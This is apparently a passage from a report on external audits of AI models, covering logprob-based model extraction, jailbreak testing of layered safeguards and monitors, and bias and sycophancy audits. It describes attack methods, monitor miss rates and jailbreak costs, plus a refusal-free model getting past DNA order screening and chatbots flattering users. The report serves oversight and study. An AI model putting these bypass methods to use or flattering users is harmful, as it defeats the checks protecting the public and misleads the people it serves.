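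The attack surface had been growing when the warning went out. OpenAI added logprobs to its chat API on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The changelog has no entry for the March restriction, so some customers found out when their software stopped working. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, one developer found that logit_bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs in the reply. The developer had a legitimate use for combining the two, which was to restrict the reported probabilities to a few chosen tokens, and asked for a workaround. A user in another thread said the API had also begun to return the 20 most likely tokens instead of five.

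The restriction made the attack more expensive but did not stop it. A customer who can set a bias but cannot see its effect on the logprobs can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses it. If that takes a bias of 7, the token's score was 7 below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues had already described this search, and said the attack is about ten times cheaper when bias and logprobs can be used together.

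Removing logit bias would have blocked every attack in both papers, but many customers use it to control a model's output. Anthropic never offered the setting, so it was not exposed to these attacks. A company's exposure depended on this minor API feature and had little to do with how carefully it trained or guarded its models.

### Do such leaks persist?

More than a year later, OpenAI's API still returned enough information for the slower search to work. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) described the search as a current way to read any token's logprob and used it as the starting point for reconstructing hidden prompts. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, October 2025) reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered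 logprobs, and only for a handful of models.

That paper also shows that recovering more of the model quickly becomes expensive. A normalisation step just before the final layer fixes the length of the hidden state, so a model's scores lie on a curved surface, a many-dimensional ellipse, within the flat space that reveals the width. Recovering the ellipse would resolve much of the ambiguity in the stolen layer. The researchers managed it for a tiny model with a width of 64. They estimated that collecting the data would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo at September 2025 prices, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By a rough extrapolation, fitting the ellipse to the larger model's data would then take thousands of years. They propose using this difficulty for accountability. A developer could give the ellipse to a trusted third party, who could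 check whether a disputed output came from the model.

Probabilities are more widely available than the October paper suggests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of the 710 model endpoints that replied, 164 (23 percent) returned logprobs. Most of these providers gave 20 per token, xAI gave eight, and Azure and Fireworks AI gave five. However, logprobs without logit bias are not enough for the 2024 attacks.

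Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, found a way to estimate the width without logit bias, using only the logprob of each token the model produces. They send prompts that mix unrelated characters, such as emoji, Braille and Arabic, so that no next token is clearly the most likely. They repeat each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that appeared for most of the prompts, and look for the drop in the resulting table of logprobs.

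On 32 open-weight models, the estimates were off by 23 percent on average. Four were exact, and twelve were within 10 percent. The worst were off by about half or more, probably because even a million repetitions had not produced enough different tokens. The method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically about 400 billion per model. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $400,000 per model.

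Ellis and colleagues also timed how long models took to start replying to long prompts, and used this to estimate the number of layers and total parameters. For models above 3 billion parameters, both estimates were off by around 50 percent, even when they supplied the true width. They tested nothing larger than 30 billion parameters and did not try the method on a commercial API, where other customers' traffic and unknown hardware would distort the timings. The results are evidence that the restrictions don't block every way of estimating a model's size, but not that this method works on today's leading models.

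In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed one API call to identify the number format a model uses for its scores. Each format can store only certain values, so the researchers looked for a single number they could add to all 20 logprobs to turn them back into storable values. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one, which takes less memory.

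Logprobs can also expose the user's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given only the 20 highest scores, could predict details of an input that the user had not asked about with better than chance accuracy. The classifier was less accurate than when it used the model's internal activations, but anyone with access to the API's replies could attempt this prediction.

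## Outside tests of safeguards against misuse

External researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to make it help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Some do this as ordinary customers. Others work at the developer's invitation, often before launch, and can see parts of the safeguards that customers can't. In the summer of 2026, both kinds of testers tried to break the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute broke its cyber safeguards in every round of testing. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, used a cheap automated method and did not break them.

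### What testers have to get past

The simplest safeguard is refusal training, which is part of the model itself. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can add more layers around it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, the company describes four for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time:

1. The model refuses requests that it recognises as harmful.
2. Classifiers read the model's activations while it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the reply, and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.
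3. A fast classifier scans every conversation for sensitive biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes any match to a "safety reasoner", a second model that sorts the reply into a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones.
4. OpenAI reviews accounts that keep triggering the monitors, and can restrict or ban them.

Vetted biologists and security professionals can apply for looser settings.

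An attacker has to pass every layer, so four should be much better than one. But the benefit is small if the layers miss the same things. OpenAI tested its conversation monitors on a set of difficult cases and reported recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitors caught:

| Domain | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the reply | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
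| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The two cybersecurity checks missed 25.1 percent and 20.2 percent of cases separately, and the overall miss rate was 19.4 percent. If the checks failed independently, both would miss only about 5 percent of cases. Assuming that "overall" counts a case as caught when either check flags it, reading the prompt as well as the reply added almost nothing. The monitors probably do better on everyday traffic, because these were hard cases chosen for the test.

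Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers when they use a jailbreak. They also look for universal jailbreaks, but there is no agreed threshold for what counts as universal. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, while OpenAI first checks whether it works on several examples and then tries it on longer tasks. Success rates mean little without knowing how much effort the attacks took, which testers report in hours or dollars.

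### Two open-weight models that refused almost everything

FAR.AI published a test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 11 May 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, used DeepSeek's official API, as any customer could. They asked for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. With any of three jailbreaks, it answered nearly all of them:

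| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Copied unchanged from social media | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second method | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third method | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first result is the most worrying. Someone else had written and publicly posted that jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier model, V3.2, so DeepSeek either had not tried to block it or had failed. The other two times are a less certain guide to what a beginner could do, because they come from professional safeguard testers.

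Struppek and colleagues do not mention any fix by DeepSeek. The company could add filters to its own service, but it cannot change copies people have already downloaded. FAR.AI's policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community.

In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported a similar result in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. They tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which had recently released the model's weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The model complied with 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests. When the researchers applied a single method, unchanged, to every request, the figure rose to as much as 99.4 percent. The method worked in every threat domain they tested.

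Both models would look almost perfect to an evaluator who only asked harmful questions directly. A high refusal rate on such questions shows that the developer trained the model to recognise them, but it is very weak evidence of how the model responds when a user makes even a small effort to get round that training.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI has also compared closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) describes a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques into many attacks. The team ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would pay to find a universal jailbreak.

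| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The team found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two models with weaker safeguards, some using only material that a person could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI argues that the model with the weakest safeguards matters most, since an attacker refused by one model will try another. That is right for knowledge that all four models have, but less true of abilities that only the most capable model has, because an attacker who needs those can't get them by switching.

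The $14,000 figures are lower bounds. A failed search can produce a lower bound. Suppose a tester tries 3,000 attacks at $5 each and none works. If one attack in 1,000 worked, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be about 5 percent (0.999 to the power of 3,000). The tester can be fairly confident that successes are rarer than that, so finding one this way would cost at least $5,000 on average. But the calculation covers only the kind of attack the tester tried, and someone with a better idea might succeed on the first attempt.

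FAR.AI similarly notes that its own numbers are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, involving an expert multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The team also held back some attacks. But the prices leave out the risk of being caught. An attacker who sent OpenAI many thousands of dollars' worth of attempted jailbreaks might lose the account long before finding one that worked.

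FAR.AI has also worked as an invited tester for OpenAI. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reported testing GPT-5 in 2025 and said its work had led to fixes at OpenAI and Google. It therefore has a relationship with two of the companies it ranks. Its earlier work may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the ranking, if OpenAI had already fixed the kinds of weakness FAR.AI looks for, but Google's model did badly even though FAR.AI's work had led to fixes there too.

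### The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI launched the model in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps.

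OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check whether the final version stopped the attack, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error. OpenAI reported this problem in the system card, which it published without outside confirmation that the most serious known cyber jailbreak was fixed.

OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its other outside testers, saying that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks they had found in cybersecurity and biology. In the biology tests, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but the safety reasoner caught the important cases. In its account of the cyber campaigns, OpenAI does not name these testers or give their hours and success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how hard they tried.

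The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, which changed the system before the next round. The institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing programs to exploit them.

OpenAI does not say how many rounds there were, what changed between them or how long each jailbreak took. It says it has "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks the institute reported, but not that the institute retested the launch version and found that they no longer worked. The institute expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Its repeated successes support that expectation, since fixing one attack had not stopped the testers from finding the next.

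Long tasks are harder for an attacker than single questions, because a model developing an exploit may take hundreds of steps and the monitors can stop it at any of them. If a monitor catches only one harmful step in 100, and each step is an independent chance of being caught, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a block is about 13 percent (0.99 to the power of 200). Even a weak monitor should therefore stop most long attacks. A jailbreak that gets through anyway probably relies on something the monitor consistently misses.

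Four private testing organisations also worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch, but doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found. Most or all of them seem to have been regular partners, since OpenAI stresses its long relationships with testers who already know its policies and safeguards. Experienced testers work faster, but regular partners also depend on being invited back.

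### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using automated methods. The search used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 percent normally, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's skill. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 percent, and after OpenAI added more safeguards, it solved none.

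The fall from 10 percent to zero applies only to that one attack, which OpenAI had studied and fixed. It is little evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new attack, and the UK institute's results show that other attacks existed. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

Comparing the institute's few hours of expert work with 80 years of computing is not quite fair, because OpenAI does not say whether the two searches ran against the same version of the safeguards, and it may have used the automated search to close many gaps before the institute began. Still, the results suggest that a developer cannot replace skilled outsiders with more computing power. The number of GPU-hours measures how much computing a company used, not how safe its product is.

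### Why two tests of the same model disagreed

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact policy wording and live feedback on what the classifiers flagged | Prompts and replies are enough for the method |
| Attacker | Experts working on one system | A toolkit that combines known techniques |
| Timing | Several rounds, with fixes between them | Results published 20 days after the system card |
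| Domains | Cyber jailbreaks reported | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber |
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | None found |

The extra access probably explains part of the difference. A tester with the institute's grey-box access could see which classifier had flagged an attempt, read the safety reasoner's explanation, and use this to plan the next attempt. OpenAI gave its four private testers much the same information and says this let them probe weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would have.

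But the other rows of the table differ too. Skilled people might have found the jailbreaks without seeing the monitor's reasoning, though more slowly. FAR.AI probably also benefited from testing after OpenAI had fixed what the institute reported. OpenAI does not report any test of the same version by a similar team with an ordinary account, so the effect of the access is unknown.

The two results are compatible. In July 2026, a person with little skill and a few hundred dollars would probably not have found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a well-informed expert team probably would have. It is uncertain whether a criminal group or intelligence service would have found one if it had time and skill but could not see OpenAI's monitors.

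### Requests that should have been refused

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could tell dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the model's results on BioTIER, a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. Answers to dual-use prompts could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The model refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

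GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 99 percent of the safe prompts. Both figures matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the dangerous questions but be useless to biologists. A developer can usually raise one figure at the expense of the other. On this test OpenAI seems to have favoured answering researchers, although other models refused more of the dangerous questions, with the best reaching 90 percent.

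The score of 66 percent is well below the 94.8 percent recall that OpenAI reports for its biology monitors, most likely because the two organisations used different questions and different standards for what should be blocked. OpenAI measured how often the monitors caught what its own policy forbids, while SecureBio measured refusals of prompts that its own experts consider high-risk. OpenAI may deliberately allow some prompts that SecureBio considers dangerous.

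Timing may also matter, because SecureBio ran BioTIER after OpenAI released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June. By then the private testers had been at work for three weeks, but OpenAI was still adjusting its safeguards, so SecureBio's figure may not describe the version released to the public in July. The result still shows that testing for jailbreaks alone isn't enough, because the model didn't refuse about a third of these high-risk questions.

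### Is it taking longer to break safeguards?

Getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models probably takes a casual attacker longer than it used to. FAR.AI found GPT-5's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons stronger than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On its leaderboard, FAR.AI also attributes the strongest safeguards of 2026 to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure is weak evidence that the safeguards are harder to bypass, because a company can block more activity by setting stricter rules without making them harder to get around.

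The time expert teams need to get past safeguards shows no clear sign of growing. The UK institute needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April, and "often" needed only hours for GPT-5.6 a few months later, despite the new activation classifiers and the much larger automated search. The safeguards may still have improved. The institute's staff had learned from earlier models and had extensive access to GPT-5.6, and both would have made the work faster. Two tests can't show whether the safeguards improved when the testers' experience and access also changed.

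The open-weight models show little sign of progress. The attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only fifteen minutes because the jailbreak already existed, and every public jailbreak that still works makes the next model easier to attack. The safeguards on Moonshot's model, released about half a year later, were nearly as easy to bypass. Two models from different companies do not establish a trend, but neither result suggests that refusal training alone is getting much harder to defeat.

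A better measurement would hold the attacker constant. FAR.AI could do this by running the same toolkit on each new model, and it plans to do something similar by keeping the leaderboard up to date. But as with other public tests, developers can block the published techniques, which would raise the measured price without making the model harder to break for an attacker with a new technique.

### What a successful bypass proves

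A successful jailbreak proves that there is a gap in the safeguards, but not that the answers would help somebody commit an attack. The answers may be wrong, incomplete or easy to find elsewhere, and the attacker still needs materials, skill and time. Most of these tests use a written rubric to decide whether an answer counts as harmful, and an answer can meet the rubric without being much use in a laboratory.

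Some evidence suggests that jailbroken models remain capable. When jailbroken, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its normal performance in biology, chemistry and coding. The UK institute's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. So a jailbreak can give an attacker nearly all of a model's abilities, and the harm then depends on what those abilities are. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets without human help.

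Weak safeguards therefore matter less on a weaker model. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Results published by NIST, the US standards agency, show that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The two institutes still warned that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulated network had no defenders, and noisy commands carried no penalty.

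Moonshot responded to the same concern by removing cyber-related data from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro, to try to limit what the model knew. On the company's own test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a version trained without such measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures, and the model still beat its predecessor. But the approach suits open-weight models, because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that the model never learned. FAR.AI's 99.4 percent measures how easily users could get K3.1 Pro to comply, not how much they would gain from it.

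Invited testers can also make safeguards look weaker than they are against attacks by the public. They see policy texts and classifier decisions that real attackers lack, and six hours of their work may equal weeks of a criminal's. But real attackers can share methods, work for months and stop once they find one jailbreak that works, while an invited team has to finish before the launch.

In some invited tests, the developer switches the safeguards off, so the tests don't measure whether they hold. For a week in April, SecureBio had pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the biological filters disabled, so that it could measure what the model knew. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also received a version without trained refusals and set it a task in evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. That version found a known method that got past one commercial screening tool on most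 attempts, though SecureBio considers the method too inconvenient to be much practical use to an attacker. The version with safeguards refused the task outright.

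## Audits of bias and of harm to users

Audits of bias and user harm measure how a system treats people who use it as intended and people others use it to judge, whereas jailbreak tests measure what a determined user can get out of a model. Most of these audits need only black-box access, so academics have been able to run them on commercial products for years.

### How an audit compares groups

The usual method is to give a system pairs of inputs that differ in one respect only. Suppose a company asks a chatbot to rate how articulate job applicants sound, from 1 to 5. An auditor writes four short messages, each in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and collects the ratings:

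| Message | Standard American English | African American English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

On average, the standard version scores half a point higher. If the company interviews everyone who scores at least 4, three of the four standard messages lead to interviews, but only two of the dialect messages do.

The average understates how differently the chatbot treats the two versions, because message 2 partly cancels out the others. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, therefore also measure the average size of the differences regardless of direction, which they call the counterfactual fairness gap. Here the gap is one point. But a chatbot often answers the same request differently when asked again, and this random variation also widens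 the gap. Kondapally and colleagues reduce this effect by collecting each rating five times and keeping the most common one.

When a question has a right answer, auditors can compare error rates across groups instead of using matched pairs. They need a test set with correct labels and enough people from every group.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known audit of this type tested face-analysis products, not chatbots. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 the products misclassified these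 shares of each group:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but 61 to 72 percent of each product's errors. A customer who saw only the overall accuracy, which ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent, would have missed this disparity.

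Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have explained the higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and members' skin tones varied widely. Darker-skinned women still had by far the highest error rates, from 23.8 to 36.0 percent. The researchers could not investigate the cause much further because none of the companies described its training data. They suggested that skin tone might not be fully responsible, and that the training data might have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the study was not fully external to Microsoft, one of the companies it tested.

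In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same test again. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first study had not named, which makes this a rare measurement of whether outside findings change products. The table gives the gap in error rates between each product's worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
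|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The named companies all released new versions within about seven months. They had received the paper in December 2017, with the other companies' names removed, and the press reported the results in February 2018. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced their updates. Amazon had resources comparable to theirs, so its gap should have been smaller too if the whole industry had been improving anyway. Public naming therefore probably caused much of the improvement.

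However, nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their gaps may have been larger then. Five companies are also a small sample, and Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own study. Kairos had responded publicly to the first study and still had a gap of 22.5 points, so the improvement may have depended on companies being named, and not just on their knowing about the problem.

It is also unclear how far the improvement extended beyond this test. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but their paper described the collection well enough for a company to rebuild it and tune a product to it. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a later audit, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on the task on which they had already been publicly audited. Companies may fix only what an audit tests. When NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on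 a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Measured error rates depend on which answers are counted. After updating its product, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which the product was at least 99 percent confident, which left out many of the difficult faces.

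### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models usually respond politely when a user mentions race, so asking them directly about racial groups can miss bias. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with prompts that didn't mention race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations and asked the models to complete sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be".

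For each adjective, the researchers divided its probability after the dialect tweet by its probability after the standard one, took the natural logarithm and averaged over all the pairs. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference on average. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 6 percent after the dialect version and 5 percent after the standard one, the ratio is 1.2 and the score for that pair is about 0.18.

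GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers named African Americans explicitly, the top five adjectives were all positive, with "passionate" and "intelligent" first. For most of the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments since 1933.

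Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to decide an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction for 68.7 percent of the dialect tweets and 62.1 percent of the standard ones. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the dialect tweets and 22.8 percent of the standard ones. They also matched dialect speakers to less prestigious jobs.

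Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, did not seem to reduce bias against African American English. GPT-3.5, which had this training, expressed much more favourable views of African Americans than its predecessor GPT-3 when the prompt named the group, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative. A comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence about human feedback in general, but it shows that a model can improve on a direct test of racial bias while keeping a less visible form of it.

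The method depends on grey-box access. OpenAI's API did not give the probabilities of all the adjectives for GPT-4, so the researchers had to leave that model out of several analyses. Companies have good reason to restrict token probabilities, because outsiders have used them to copy part of a model, but the restrictions also make this kind of audit harder.

### What later dialect audits found

Three studies published in 2026 tested newer models for dialect bias. All three found that dialect still changed the results, but their findings differ on how. None tested a flagship closed model of 2026.

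Kondapally and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a closed OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0-mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, all three gave the standard version higher scores on positive traits and lower scores on negative ones, though many of the differences were small. The bias generally grew when the models saw both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size, which is the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the differences, rose by about 52 percent. Ranking job applicants is closer to the side-by-side test, so audits that present one text at a time may underestimate the bias.

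Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. However, Hofmann and colleagues asked models about a racial group, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled the dialect of a particular tweet and had the model rate it. A model could describe a group in flattering terms and still rate its members' writing lower.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) applied the probability method to housing, using ten open-weight models. It tested how the models would describe a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate from a single sentence, and added two Nigerian varieties, Standard English and Pidgin. Compared with standard American English, negative adjectives were on average about 17 percent more likely after African American English and about 13 percent more likely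 after Nigerian Pidgin, but about 15 percent less likely after Nigerian Standard English. For a neighbour who wrote in Pidgin, the word "foreign" rose most in probability.

Those averages are less impressive when compared with the study's control. When the researchers replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as a person who likes red and a person who likes blue, the probabilities still moved, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. Some of the Pidgin results also look more like confusion than prejudice, since both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely for a roommate. The evidence for bias against African American English is stronger because all ten models associated it with more negative adjectives in the roommate test, and nine did in the neighbour test.

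The third study, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), examined how chatbots answer users rather than how they judge them. It collected more than 24,000 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B. Users who said they were Black were refused more often, and the answers they got were further from a reference text. When the request was in dialect and did not mention race, refusals fell almost to zero, but answers on sensitive topics were more negative in tone.

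This design leaves room for other explanations. The prompts that stated an identity also gave the user's occupation, while the dialect prompts did not. The researchers also represented each dialect with a single rewritten instruction, which they drafted with a language model's help and checked against linguistic guidelines. They present their findings as evidence of how models react to signs of a dialect, not to the way native speakers write.

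### Agreement with users and answers to people in distress

Bias audits compare groups, but a chatbot can also harm users by treating everyone badly in the same way. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how 11 leading models and people responded to requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The tests included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer about half the time.

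Reddit users may be harsher than most people's friends, so the choice of comparison could explain part of that difference. The team also ran two experiments, with 1,604 participants, that don't depend on Reddit users' judgments. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

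Audits of replies to people in distress usually need clinicians to judge what a good answer is. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians rated how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never did so for the very-high-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk.

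Repeating the questions made rare dangerous answers easier to catch, but the researchers sent each question on its own. A person in crisis may talk to a chatbot for weeks, and a test of single questions cannot show whether its replies get worse over a long conversation.

### A bias that outsiders could explain only with internal data

All these audits can show that a system treats people differently, but most cannot show why. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the cause of bias in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The researchers could do this because they had much more than black-box access. A large hospital's records gave them the algorithm's inputs and scores, what it was designed to predict, and the later health and costs of about 6,000 Black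 and 43,500 white patients.

At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had designed it to predict health-care costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients in the United States cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The algorithm predicted costs well, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

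A matched-pair test would have missed this bias, because two records that differed only in being labelled Black or white would have received the same score. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' actual health, and they could explain it because they knew what the algorithm was predicting.

The researchers calculated from the records that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which cut the measured bias by 84 percent.

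### Do test prompts resemble real use?

Hofmann and colleagues asked chatbots to sentence defendants on the basis of a single tweet. Courts don't do this, so critics can reasonably ask how much the experiment shows about real decisions. Hofmann and colleagues reply that the artificial set-up isolates the effect of dialect, since nothing else in the prompt changes. They also ran a more realistic version that replaced the translated tweets with 2,000 unrelated tweets from each dialect, because people who speak differently often talk about different things, and the results were broadly the same. That answers the objection that the translated tweets were unnatural, but not the objection that the sentencing scenario was unrealistic.

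Artificial tests can also make a system look better than it is in use. Buolamwini and Gebru chose well-lit official portraits of people facing the camera, and expected higher error rates on everyday photographs. The side-by-side ratings by Kondapally and colleagues were more realistic than single ratings and showed more bias.

But small changes in a prompt's wording can also produce effects in a test, because they can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably. Hofmann and colleagues therefore averaged over several phrasings, and the colour test by Abdullah and Orji provides a useful baseline. A result that holds across many phrasings and exceeds such a baseline is unlikely to be due to wording.

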